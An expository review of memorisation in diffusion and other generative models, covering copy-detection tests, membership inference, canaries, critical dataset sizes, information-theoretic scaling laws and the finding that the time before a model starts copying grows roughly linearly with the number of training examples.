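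The gap can appear before any copies do, though. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* describes a diffusion model, trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, that had produced no copies when its losses separated. Copies then became steadily more common, but still made up only about 1% of outputs at the end of training. Dating the onset of memorisation by the first copy would therefore give a later step than dating it by the losses.

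How early in training one finds the first copy also depends on how many outputs one checks. If one output in 10,000 is a copy, a sample of 1,000 will have no copies about 90% of the time, while a sample of 32,768 will have about three on average.

Memorisation can also begin before the gap is visible. In *Early-stopping Too Late?*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues found traces of memorisation before overfitting in diffusion models trained on artificial data whose exact scores were known. They point out that stopping at the best held-out loss gives no explicit guarantee against memorisation. One reason is that the loss is an average. If a model has a loss of 0.12 on each of 10,000 photographs and then memorises ten of them so well that their loss drops to zero, the average falls only to 0.11988, a change that the ordinary fluctuations of training would hide.

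Tracking the loss on particular examples avoids this problem and can reveal memorisation long before a strict copy test does. By step 10,000 of Pythia-1B's training, greedy decoding already gave the correct next token more than 80% of the time on sequences that the finished model could recite. At 80% accuracy, a model would still get 32 tokens in a row right only about once in 1,300 attempts, if errors were independent.

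### Are the outputs too close to the training set?

Measuring the loss gap requires the model's predictions, which are not always available. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) uses only the training set, a held-out set and a set of outputs. It measures the distance from each held-out example and each output to the nearest training example. New outputs should be about as far from the training set as held-out examples are.

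To compare the two sets, pair every output with every held-out example and count the pairs in which the output is farther from the training set. Suppose the held-out distances are 5, 7 and 9 and the output distances are 2, 4 and 8. The output is farther in 2 of the 9 pairs, or 22%, when a fair model would average 50%. Three examples prove nothing, so the next step is to ask how unusual the count is. With a held-out examples, b outputs and a count of U,

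Z = (U − ab/2) / √(ab(a + b + 1)/12).

Z is the number of standard deviations from the fair result. With 100 examples in each set, a share of 22% gives Z = −6.8, far beyond what chance would explain.

A model may copy one kind of image and draw another kind badly. The badly drawn images lie far from the training set and can cancel out the copies in the overall count. Meehan and colleagues therefore divided the data into groups of similar examples, calculated Z in each group, and averaged the results. In one model of handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one group and +3.30 in another. Finer groups require more held-out data. For an image model with only 50 held-out images per category, Meehan and colleagues could use just three groups.

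The test responded to deliberate copying that several standard quality scores, including FID, missed. But it detects general closeness to the training set, which Majhi and Bagchi's adversarial network showed is not the same as copying.

The test can also miss copies when they are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are exact copies and the rest are fair. The share of pairs in which the output is farther falls only from 50% to 49.5%. With 1,000 examples in each set, Z would average about −0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance. A nearest-neighbour test on the same 1,000 outputs would find about ten copies.

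### Was this example in the training set?

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a model trained on a particular example. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the example and guess that it was in the training set if the loss is unusually low. To choose the cut-off, one needs comparable examples that were not in the training set.

Membership inference gives only a weak signal for large models. Proboszcz (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, found that it had limited success on open audio models trained on large and varied collections, and that pooling the evidence from many recordings worked better. To see why, suppose that training on a clip lowers its loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between clips. A guess about whether a single clip was in the training data would then be right about 52% of the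 time. But with 2,500 suspect clips and 2,500 clips that were certainly not in the training data, the difference between the two groups' average losses would be about 3.5 times its standard error.

Researchers at Télécom Paris and the streaming company Deezer studied training data in music models in a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, according to Sina's *巴黎电信学院等揭秘：AI音乐生成模型一直在"偷偷记住"训练数据* (2026). For models that generate sound from noise, one can mix recordings with different amounts of noise and compare the model's errors on training recordings with its errors on recordings held out of training. A consistent difference is evidence that a recording was in the training data, even if the model never outputs anything like it. An artist could pool this evidence across their songs to show that a company had trained on their catalogue, but it would not show which songs the model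 had memorised or whether it could reproduce any of them.

### Inserting random text

All these comparisons depend on held-out examples that resemble the training examples in every way except membership. A developer can guarantee this before training starts. For example, the developer could write 2,000 sentences, each containing a random nine-digit number, then randomly choose 1,000 for the training set and keep the rest as controls. Because the choice is random, a clear difference in how well the model predicts the two groups can only come from training on the inserted sentences. The numbers also cannot be guessed from general knowledge, so common phrases cannot produce false positives.

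Researchers call the inserted texts canaries. *The Secret Sharer* scores each one by ranking it against all the alternatives that could have taken its place:

exposure = log₂(number of possible numbers) − log₂(rank of the inserted number).

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. If the model gives the inserted number a higher probability than all the others, its rank is 1 and its exposure is about 30. A number that was not in the training data would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. The score can therefore reveal partial memorisation, as when a number ranks thousandth out of a billion but would almost never appear in an output.

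The method works only for someone who controls the training data, so it cannot show whether a finished model has memorised texts that nobody planted. A model may also memorise random digits at a different rate from ordinary prose. But the researcher can decide exactly how often each text appears, and can measure the effect of repetition by inserting some numbers once and others 100 times. This effect is harder to isolate with text from the web, because the most repeated texts may also be the easiest to predict.

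## How does the number of training examples decide whether a diffusion model copies?

Near the end of training, a diffusion model trained on few enough images produces almost nothing but copies, while one trained on enough images produces almost none, even though copying would still lower its loss. The change happens over roughly a tenfold range in the number of training images. Where that range lies depends on the model, the images and the length of training.

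### The first measurements

In 2023 Yoon, Choi and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that diffusion models, unlike classifiers, generalise only when they fail to memorise their training sets. The one-third rule for identifying copies comes from this work. Yoon and colleagues suspected that models fail to memorise when the dataset is large and the network is narrow, and that one model might copy some classes of image while generalising on others.

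Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested how small a training set must be before a diffusion model starts to copy. They first trained EDM, a leading image model of the time with about 56 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Samples of 10,000 outputs contained no copies at any point in training. Cutting the training set to 20,000 or 10,000 images made almost no difference, but copies appeared when it was cut to 5,000 or 2,000. When the team trained ten times longer, for 40,000 epochs, more than 90% of outputs were copies for a model trained on 1,000 images, but still only a small share were for one trained on 5,000.

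Models were compared by the largest number of training examples, n, at which at least 90% of their outputs are copies. This number was estimated by training on several dataset sizes and interpolating.

| Images and network | Largest n with 90% copies |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, standard network | about 1,000 |
| 16 × 16 pixels, standard network | just over 4,000 |
| 8 × 8 pixels, standard network | about 8,000 |
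| 32 × 32 pixels, 2.5 times the width | about 5,000 |
| 32 × 32 pixels, 6 times the depth | 1,000 to 2,000 |

In the first two rows, the same network reached its limit at about the same total number of pixel values. A thousand colour images of 32 × 32 pixels contain about 3.1 million values, and so do 4,000 images of 16 × 16. This pattern does not hold at 8 × 8, where the network reached its limit at 8,000 images, which contain only 1.5 million values. The variety of the images mattered much less, as training sets drawn from five classes and from ten gave nearly identical limits.

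Labels had a much larger effect. Many image models receive a label, such as "dog", with each training image so that users can later request a picture of a dog. Gu and colleagues found that random labels increased copying about as much as true ones. With 5,000 images, replacing a single shared label with 1,000 randomly assigned ones raised the copying rate from about 10% to over 90%. When they gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, more than 65% of outputs were copies, while the model trained without labels copied none.

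A plausible reason is that the relevant n is the number of images per label. With 5,000 images and 1,000 labels, each label has about five images. The labelled network has some extra parameters to process the labels, but the result still suggests that EDM had the capacity to memorise much more of CIFAR-10 than it did in the unlabelled runs.

The number of training examples still affected copying in Stable Diffusion, which had already trained on billions of images. Gu and colleagues continued training all the weights of its main network on sets of photographs from ten categories. When the captions named the category, 47% of outputs were copies with 400 photographs, 11% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 2,000.

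### Two models that never shared a photograph

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained models in pairs to study what a model learns once it stops copying. They shrank photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA collection to 80 × 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. Then they drew two training sets with no photograph in common and trained a 7.6-million-parameter network on each. They repeated this for set sizes n from 1 to 100,000, always for 1,000 epochs, so every model trained on each of its photographs 1,000 times.

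For comparison, both models started generation from the same random noise. When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the models produced near-exact copies from their own training sets, so the two faces differed. With 1,000 photographs each, the outputs resembled training photographs but had distorted regions. With 100,000 each, the two models produced almost the same face, which did not resemble any photograph in either set.

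This agreement is stronger evidence of novelty than a low copying rate, because a model that reproduced its training photographs could not agree so closely with a model that had never trained on them. Some starting points still led the two models to different faces. The team also found close agreement with photographs of bedrooms, and with a network of 700,000 parameters, for which 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 × 32 pixels were enough.

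Agreement is weaker evidence of fidelity, because two networks of the same design could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore separate a model's variance, which is how much it changes with the training set, from its bias, which is the error that remains whichever set it is trained on. Their experiment shows that the variance falls nearly to zero, but for real photographs they could judge the bias only from image quality.

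Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found that larger images require more training data before the gap between training and held-out error closes. They enlarged the network along with the images, from 360,000 parameters at 20 × 20 pixels to 31 million at 160 × 160. Even so, the required n rose much less between 80 × 80 and 160 × 160 than between 40 × 40 and 80 × 80. Gu and colleagues' models stopped copying at a smaller n when the images were larger, but their network stayed the same size, so larger images used up its capacity sooner.

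### Why larger models can copy larger datasets

The critical dataset size is the number of examples above which a model of a given size no longer copies, however long it trains. It should grow with model size, p, because the exact denoiser is a weighted average of all the training images, and a network that reproduces it must somehow contain them all. Ye (2026), in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, proved that the network size needed to represent the empirical score grows with the number of training images, n, whereas a smaller network can represent the population score. Adding images therefore increases the network size needed for copying without making the true distribution more complicated.

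A network too small to store every training example could still store some of them. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied when a network would do this. Their training examples come from a few clusters, each a Gaussian cloud, and they compared two idealised denoisers. The first is based on the true clusters and generalises perfectly. The second stores M of the n examples and denoises as if they were the whole training set, so it generates only copies of those M. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesised that a trained model with room for M examples copies if the second denoiser has the lower training loss, and generalises otherwise.

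A rough calculation at one noise level illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the examples in a cluster vary with standard deviation s in each of d directions, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The generalising denoiser cannot fully separate noise from natural variation, so its average squared error is s²d/2. The copying denoiser makes almost no error on examples it has stored. Given a noisy version of any other example, it returns a stored one instead, with a squared error of about 2s²d. The two average losses are equal when the model has not stored a quarter of the examples. A model with room for 750 examples would therefore have a lower loss by copying only if n is below 1,000.

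Buchanan and colleagues derived the crossover for the loss over all noise levels. In their experiments, their result accurately predicted the model size at which diffusion models trained by gradient descent switched from generalising to copying. In this simplified setting, the critical dataset size grows in proportion to p. However, the data came from a handful of Gaussian clusters and the models had the same simple mathematical form, which does not describe photographs.

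### Outputs that are neither copies nor fully new

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied the transition between the two idealised denoisers by treating a diffusion model as an associative memory. An associative memory, such as the Hopfield network of 1982, stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given a damaged pattern, it moves downhill until it reaches a stored one. If the network has to store too many patterns, new low points, which physicists call spurious states, appear where no pattern was stored.

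For a diffusion model that follows the empirical score, the energy at noise level σ is

E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²).

The same sum appears in the exact denoiser, and the score points downhill. For the training set of one black and one white pixel, mid-grey is the only low point when σ is above 1, and it matches neither training image.

Pham and colleagues looked for such states by checking each output for near-duplicates in the training set and among the model's other outputs. A copy has a near-duplicate in the training set. A spurious output has none there, but the model generates it more than once. An output with no near-duplicate in either place counts as generalised. For each model, they generated four times as many images as its training set contained, so that repeated outputs had a chance to appear.

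Researchers trained diffusion models on four collections: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches. For each collection, they used 38 dataset sizes, from two images up to the full collection. In all four, as the number of training examples grew, copies became rarer and generalised outputs more common. Spurious outputs peaked at the transition from copying to generalising and then declined. For example, one model repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none. In a simpler test, the training examples were points on a circle. With two points, the model copied them; with nine, its outputs also clustered at new spots; and with 1,000, its outputs lay all around the circle.

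The team also measured how much noise they could add to an output before the model failed to restore it. Copies tolerated the most noise, followed by spurious outputs and then generalised outputs. This fits the idea that spurious outputs, like copies, are low points in the landscape.

However, the theory assumes that the network learns the exact empirical score. At low noise, the energy corresponding to that score has low points only at the training examples, so spurious outputs must come from networks that have not learned it exactly. The associative-memory account explains what these outputs look like, but it does not determine the number of training examples n at which a particular network will produce them. The evidence from large models is also limited. Pham and colleagues present a few hand-picked Stable Diffusion images as possible spurious outputs.

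### How much one image reveals about the training set

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on different photographs. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) quantified the same idea as model information, which measures how much a generated image reveals about which model made it, and so about that model's training set.

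Suppose you have to work out which of 100 models, each trained on a different training set, generated an image. If the models copy, you can find the image in one of the training sets, and you have learned log 100, or about 4.6 nats (1.44 bits each). If all the models generate the same range of new images, you learn nothing. With an unlimited number of possible training sets, an exact copy would carry infinite information, so Pai and colleagues add a little noise to each image before measuring.

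They calculate model information from the differences between the models' scores:

model information = ∫ σ × (average of ‖s(x) − s̄(x)‖²) dσ.

Here s is the score of the model that made the noisy image x, and s̄ is the average score over all the models, weighted towards those more likely to have produced x. The integral runs from the trace of noise to the highest noise level. The team could not average over every possible training set, so they approximated that average with two models and evaluated two others against it. In a test on small pictures of clothing, estimates from four models were on average 7% higher than those from ten.

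To predict how model information should depend on n, they first solved a much simpler problem. The true distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d directions. The "model" is another Gaussian, with variances and correlations calculated from n training examples. Writing η for n/d, the model information per direction is

h(η) = ℓ(1 − η) + ½[η log η + η + (1 − η) log(1 − η)] when n is below d,

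h(η) = ½[1 + (η − 1) log(1 − 1/η)] when n is d or more,

where ℓ is the logarithm of 1 divided by the standard deviation of the added noise. These formulas hold for large n and d and very little noise.

Below n = d, the training examples do not cover every direction. In each of the d − n missing directions the model has no variation at all, and which directions are missing depends on the training set. Each one adds ℓ to the model information. At n = d the last missing direction disappears. Beyond that, only small errors in the estimated variances distinguish one model from another, and the total falls as about d²/(4n). For d = 1,000 and ℓ = 5, the formulas give:

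| n | Model information (nats) | d²/(4n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,387 | – |
| 500 | 2,403 | – |
| 900 | 787 | – |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 153 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 25 |

Pai and colleagues acknowledge that this simple model never reproduces individual examples. When n is less than d, its outputs are new mixtures of the training examples. It therefore models how strongly outputs depend on the training set, and in real networks strong dependence tends to go along with copying.

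### The law for trained networks

Pai and colleagues then trained real diffusion models on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. They used four model sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, and twelve dataset sizes, from 10 to 100,000 images. For each combination, they trained four models on separately drawn training sets.

Model information fell gradually, over more than a tenfold range of n, instead of changing abruptly at one value. To account for this, the team assumed that a network learns many groups of features and that each group behaves like the Gaussian problem with its own number of directions, m. The full law is

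I(p, n) = F(p) + A(p) × average of m h(n/m), with m = n_c(p) × e^(0.62z),

where z is a standard normal random number. About two-thirds of the groups lie within a factor of 1.9 of n_c(p), the fitted critical size. With q for p divided by 32 million, the fit to ImageNet gives

n_c = 603 q^0.35, A = 7.5 q^−0.48, F = 220 + 40 q^−0.80 and ℓ = 13.75.

F(p) is what remains when all the models train on the same data. It reflects random differences between training runs and errors in the estimate.

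| Parameters | Fitted critical size n_c | n at which half of outputs are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 | about 90 |
| 20 million | 511 | about 140 |
| 44 million | 673 | about 175 |
| 83 million | 836 | about 185 |

Copies had almost disappeared just above n_c. Beyond the transition, the difference between model information and its value on the full dataset fell roughly as 1/n, as in the Gaussian problem. Using one group size instead of a range raises the typical error of the fit from about 12% to 28%, so the range is necessary. The fitted ℓ agrees less closely with the theory. It is about three times the value of roughly 4.5 that corresponds to the noise the team added, and fixing ℓ at that lower value doubles the error.

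Around the transition, image quality unexpectedly worsened before it improved as the training set grew. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between sets of generated and real images, where lower is better. The team's largest model, trained on 710 CIFAR-10 images, had an FID of 30.6, and 61% of its outputs were copies. With 2,900 images, almost none were copies, but the outputs were blurred and the FID was 89.2. FID fell to 23.1 with 6,500 images and 7.8 with all 50,000. A developer who had fewer than 3,000 images and judged models by FID alone would therefore prefer the one that copies. The blurred images appear at the same stage as the spurious outputs, but Pai and colleagues did not check whether their models generated the same blurred image repeatedly.

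They also proved that low model information limits copying. The average copying rate can exceed a baseline by at most √(1 − e^(−I)), where I is the model information in nats. The baseline is the rate at which outputs of models trained on other data would match the training set by chance. At I = 0.01, the copying rate can be at most 10 percentage points above the baseline. But on ImageNet the measured model information never fell below about 200 nats, where the limit is essentially 100 points and rules nothing out. For real networks, the connection between model information and copying is therefore a strong observed correlation (0.93), not a proven limit.

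### How far the law extrapolates

To test the law, Pai and colleagues fitted it to the three smaller ImageNet models and predicted the results for the largest. They predicted copying rates of 22% at n = 400 and 3.3% at n = 630, and measured 17% and 2.7%. Model information was harder to predict near the transition. At n = 630, they predicted 31,700 nats and measured 20,100.

They then trained the largest model on 250,000 images, more than in any run used for the fit. The law predicted 235 nats and an FID of 33.5, and they measured 221 nats and an FID of 28.5. It also correctly predicted no copies. This was a fairly easy test, because nearly all the predicted information at that n is F(p), which does not depend on n, and copies were unlikely with a dataset 299 times the critical size. In a harder test, they fitted the law only to the smaller ImageNet datasets and predicted the results for the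 larger ones. Those predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6, while the same test on CIFAR-10 gave errors of about 11%.

How fast the critical size grows with p remains unsettled. Under the ImageNet law, doubling the critical size takes about seven times as many parameters, but in the simplified setting of Buchanan and colleagues it takes only twice as many. The widest network of Gu and colleagues had roughly six times as many parameters as their standard one and could copy four or five times as many images, but adding parameters through depth barely increased the number it could copy. Pai and colleagues increased width and depth together, and on ImageNet the critical size stayed at a little over five times the width. Width may therefore predict the critical size better than the total number of parameters does.

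Training length also affects these limits. Marion and Wu argue that standard networks have the capacity to memorise their training sets, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why they don't copy. Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest this. The 83-million-parameter model of Pai and colleagues copied 61% of the time after training on each of its 710 images about 1,800 times. Gu and colleagues reached the same copying rate with 2,000 images and a network less than half as large, after training on each image 40,000 times. The fitted critical sizes therefore apply to one training schedule, and longer training would probably raise them.

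## How long can a diffusion model train before it starts to copy?

In experiments on small datasets, the number of training steps before a diffusion model starts to copy is roughly proportional to the number of training examples, n. The number of steps it needs to produce good images is about the same whatever n is. With enough examples, a model therefore produces good, new images for a long stretch of training before it starts to copy. A developer who stops training during that stretch avoids most copying.

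### Good faces at 100,000 steps, copies at 300n

Bonnaire and colleagues measured both times on CelebA faces, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. They trained 18 U-Nets, a standard network design for image diffusion, with n from 128 to 32,768 and 1 to 16 million parameters. They did not use random flips or shifts, a common way to enlarge a dataset, so n is the exact number of different images each model trained on. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, measured FID against held-out faces and counted copies with the one-third rule.

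In the main experiment, the network had 4 million parameters and each batch held 512 images, or all n if there were fewer. FID fell quickly and levelled off near step 100,000, whatever n was. This is the generalisation time, τ_gen. The share of copies stayed at zero for longer and then began to rise, at a step that depended strongly on n. To compare datasets, the team divided each copying curve by its final value and plotted it against τ/n instead of τ. The curves then lay on top of one another, and all began to rise near τ/n = 300. In short,

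τ_gen ≈ 100,000 and τ_mem ≈ 300n.

The two times are equal when n is about 333, which is where the window of good, novel output opens. The rule gives these values for other datasets:

| n | Onset of copying (300n steps) | Steps between good quality and onset |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 | none |
| 333 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 307,000 | 207,000 |
| 4,096 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 9.7 million |

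A model trained on 128 faces starts copying before its images are good, so no stopping point gives images that are both good and new. With 1,024 faces, the images become good well before copying starts. That model had an FID of 35.1 and produced no copies at step 190,000, but 47.2% of its outputs were copies at step 1.62 million. These copying rates are consistent with copying starting near step 307,000, but also with it starting much later.

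At 300n steps with batches of 512, the model has trained on each face about 154,000 times, whatever the dataset size n. When each step used the whole dataset, so that the model saw every face once per step, the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n. This suggests that repetition alone doesn't determine when copying starts.

The team also tracked the training and held-out losses at a single low noise level. The two losses separated at a training step proportional to n, before the first copies appeared. The network apparently has to overfit for some time before it starts to copy training images.

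The longest run, with 32,768 faces, lasted 11 million steps, 12% past the predicted onset of 9.8 million. A clear gap between the training and held-out losses should have opened by then, but the two were still close. The gap had been shrinking as n grew, and a network with 4 million parameters may have been near its critical dataset size. Alternatively, the onset at this n may come later than 300n. Either way, the run does not confirm the rule for the largest dataset. A longer run would have taken a lot of time, since 11 million steps take more than eleven days at the reported speed of 2 million steps in about 50 hours on two graphics processors.

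### Wider networks reach both stages sooner

The width of a U-Net, W, is the number of features it computes at each pixel in its first layers. Bonnaire and colleagues tried widths of 16, 32 and 64. Doubling the width roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and halved both times:

τ_gen ≈ 3,000,000/W and τ_mem ≈ 9,600n/W.

The 9,600 is the 300 from the main experiment multiplied by its width of 32. For 1,024 faces, the formulas give:

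| Width | Parameters | Good quality | Onset of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 188,000 steps | 614,000 steps |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 steps | 307,000 steps |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 steps | 154,000 steps |

Dividing one formula by the other cancels W and gives τ_mem/τ_gen ≈ n/313. With 1,024 faces, each of the three networks can therefore train for about 3.3 times as long as it needs for good quality before it starts to copy. A larger network starts to copy sooner but also reaches good quality sooner, so the smallest n that allows good quality without copying is about the same for larger and smaller networks.

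The team summarised these results in a phase diagram with n on one axis and p on the other. For each network, they found the smallest n that gave no copies if training stopped at τ_gen, 3τ_gen or 8τ_gen. The formulas above put these boundaries near 310, 940 and 2,500 images. With fewer images than the boundary, the model has started to copy by the chosen stopping time.

The boundary rises as training continues, and the team expects it to settle at the critical dataset size. Because the map covers only three widths, the boundary's shape for larger p is still only roughly known.

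To check that the pattern did not depend on faces or U-Nets, the team trained a much simpler network, with 102,000 parameters, on points from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure how far the model's distribution was from it. That distance fell nearly to zero at a step that did not depend on n, and copying again began later, at a step proportional to n. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, the method most developers use to adjust parameters, preserved the pattern but made both stages happen much earlier. The factor of 300 in 300n therefore depends on the training setup, and only the proportionality to n may be general.

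### The same law with half a billion parameters

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart found the law independently at about the same time. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, they trained U-Nets with about 0.5 billion parameters on 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Each run used Adam with a batch size of 128 and lasted 262,144 steps, and they repeated every run three times.

In every run, copying increased after the training and held-out losses separated. By the end, the copying rate ranged from 100% for the smaller datasets to 1% for the largest, which had n = 16,384 images. Training on that dataset lasted 262,144 steps, so this model was already copying at 16n steps, whereas copying took about 300n steps on the greyscale faces.

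The team defined the onset as the step at which the gap between the losses passed a fixed threshold, and fitted τ_mem ∝ n^β, where β = 1 means that doubling the dataset doubles the time to onset. They found β close to 1 for each of several thresholds. A curve fitted only to datasets of up to 2,048 images predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value. A developer could use the same method to choose a stopping point, by measuring the onset in a few short runs on small subsets and extrapolating to the full dataset.

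For the model trained on 16,384 images, stopping at the onset gave an FID of 5.4 with no copies. The team computed this FID against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the model could not score well just by reproducing its own training images. FID was best around the onset, then worsened as the outputs became less varied. Only about 1% of outputs were copies even at the end, so most of the lost variety must have come from something short of copying.

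Other groups have found the same proportionality. Marion and Wu confirmed it on CIFAR-10, and *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1 on synthetic data for both diffusion and autoregressive models. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin et al., 2026), a follow-up from Bonnaire's group, attributes the delay to how slowly models learn details specific to single images.

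The number of steps per image, by contrast, varies widely. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, also used greyscale CelebA faces at 32 × 32 pixels. When they trained on 10,240 images, copying began at around 100,000 steps, or about 10n. The 300n rule would have predicted about 3 million steps.

### Two models that agree and then part

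*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* repeated Kadkhodaie and colleagues' comparison of two models trained on separate sets of faces, but tracked both models throughout training. Each model trained on 2,048 CelebA faces.

Until copying began, the two models produced nearly identical faces. After that, their outputs grew steadily less alike, and each model's faces moved closer to its own training photographs. So two models can agree after training on only 2,048 faces each, if training stops early enough. However, some of the shared faces had plausible parts that did not fit together, which suggests that the models had learned the local structure of faces but not all of the global structure.

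Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) ran a more sensitive version of this experiment in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* and found that the models' outputs diverge earlier. They followed the set-up of Bonnaire and colleagues, trained 15 models on 1,024 faces each and averaged over many pairs. The outputs of two models were most alike early in training and began to diverge well before the held-out loss reached its lowest point. At that point, the two faces generated from the same noise could differ substantially, and some resembled the nearest training photograph. Yet at every checkpoint, fewer than one output in 1,000 counted as a copy.

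This result on real faces matches what Garnier-Brun and colleagues found on artificial data. It does not contradict the linear law, which concerns outright copies and widening loss gaps.

The held-out loss can also keep falling while a model learns to copy, so waiting for it to rise before stopping doesn't always prevent copying. Sule and colleagues trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. Every model except the one trained on 4,096 photographs reached a copying rate of 100% by about a million steps, and the held-out loss fell throughout.

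### Stable Diffusion and text

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* tested a much larger system, Stable Diffusion 2.1, by continuing to train only its main denoising network on subsets of up to 8,192 captioned web images, in batches of 16. The gap between the losses again opened after a number of training steps proportional to n.

They then generated 200 images at each of two checkpoints and used the copy-detection network SSCD to compare each one with its nearest training image. After 8,192 steps, or 16 passes over each image, the outputs were about as close to the training images as those images were to one another. After 262,144 steps, or 512 passes, the similarity had doubled and some outputs were recognisable copies. Two hundred outputs are too few to estimate a low copying rate, so the earlier checkpoint might also copy occasionally.

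The text experiments used MD4, a diffusion model that hides random characters. The model had about 165 million parameters and trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. The largest set is roughly as long as *The Great Gatsby*. The training time before copying began was again roughly proportional to the number of passages, n, with an exponent close to 1. After 524,288 steps on the largest set, the model reproduced whole passages with a few wrong letters, such as "one eight nine flve" for "one eight nine five".

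The law is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of U-Nets or Gaussian noise, because it holds for text as well as images, and the text model, MD4, uses neither.

### From thousands of images to billions

These experiments show that, for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 images, a diffusion model can produce good, new images for a long time before it starts to copy, and that the time before copying starts grows about linearly with n. They also show that a network large enough to copy its whole training set can still produce no copies if training stops in time.

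Commercial image models train on far more images, about 2 billion for Stable Diffusion 2.1. If copying began at 10n steps, the lowest of the figures above, it would start after 20 billion steps. Even at the speed of the small greyscale face model, that would take about 57 years. Marion and Wu think this argument largely explains why large models rarely copy. But they present the claim that practical datasets are large enough as a conjecture, and acknowledge that some of their findings may not hold at larger scales.

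The extrapolation from 16,384 images to 2 billion multiplies n by about 120,000, while the successful prediction on CIFAR-10 covered a factor of 8. But if the exponent were 0.9 instead of 1, copying would begin only about three times sooner, after 18 years instead of 57.

The number of training steps per image before copying starts is less certain. It varied about thirtyfold between two experiments on similar greyscale faces, and it is lower for wider networks. Large developers also use bigger batches, which would make copying start earlier if the effect that Marion and Wu measured on CIFAR-10 holds at scale. No experiment has measured when copying starts in a large model trained from scratch on billions of images.

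Models also start to copy some examples earlier than others, which an average onset doesn't show. In experiments with an artificial grammar, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models copied common types of example earlier than rare ones. Real datasets also contain many duplicates, and Stable Diffusion reproduced the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz much earlier in training than the linear law would predict for a typical image.

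## Why does a larger dataset delay copying, and is repetition the cause?

The loss of a diffusion model is an average over its n training examples, so a detail found in only one example has a weight of about 1/n. Gradient descent first fits what the examples have in common, at a speed that does not depend on n, and later fits the details of single examples, at a speed proportional to 1/n. Two mathematical analyses of simplified networks support this explanation. The model also trains on each example less often when the dataset is larger, which could explain the delay in most of the experiments, but not in those where the batch size grows with the dataset.

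### Why gradient descent fits shared patterns first

A model simple enough to solve by hand has to learn the brightness of each of n cat photographs. Its prediction for photograph i is c + qᵢ, where c is shared by all the photographs and qᵢ is used only for photograph i. Every parameter starts at zero, the loss is the average of half the squared error, and each training step uses all n photographs.

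Raising c changes all n predictions, so the slope of the loss along c is the average error. Raising qᵢ changes one prediction out of n, so the slope along qᵢ is the error on that photograph divided by n. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves every parameter by a tenth of its slope. Each step therefore removes about 10% of the error in the average brightness, but only 10%/n of the error in each photograph's difference from that average.

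| Steps | Error left in the average | Error left in individual differences, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

After 100 steps, the model has learned the average and predicts nearly the same brightness for every photograph, including ones it has never seen. Memorising the individual photographs takes thousands more steps, and ten times as many steps when there are ten times as many photographs. Every step uses every photograph, so the larger dataset cannot be delaying memorisation by making the model use each photograph less often.

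The average and the individual differences are examples of modes, which are patterns of error that shrink independently of one another. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ, which sets its speed. With learning rate α,

error after τ steps = initial error × (1 − αλ)^τ ≈ initial error × e^(−αλτ).

Here λ is 1 + 1/n for the average and 1/n for the individual differences. Any model that sums fixed features with adjustable weights and is trained on squared error splits into modes this way. A real network has no parameters reserved for single photographs, so its modes may not divide as neatly.

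### A network with a frozen first layer

Bonnaire and colleagues found the same division in a small network that they could solve almost completely. The network has one layer of H hidden units and computes the score of a noisy example x, a list of d numbers, as

s(x) = A tanh(Wx/√d) / √H.

The matrix W turns x into H hidden values, and the matrix A combines them into a score. W is random and fixed, so training adjusts only A. The hidden values for a given x therefore stay the same throughout training, and the equation for A has an exact solution in which each mode shrinks at its own rate.

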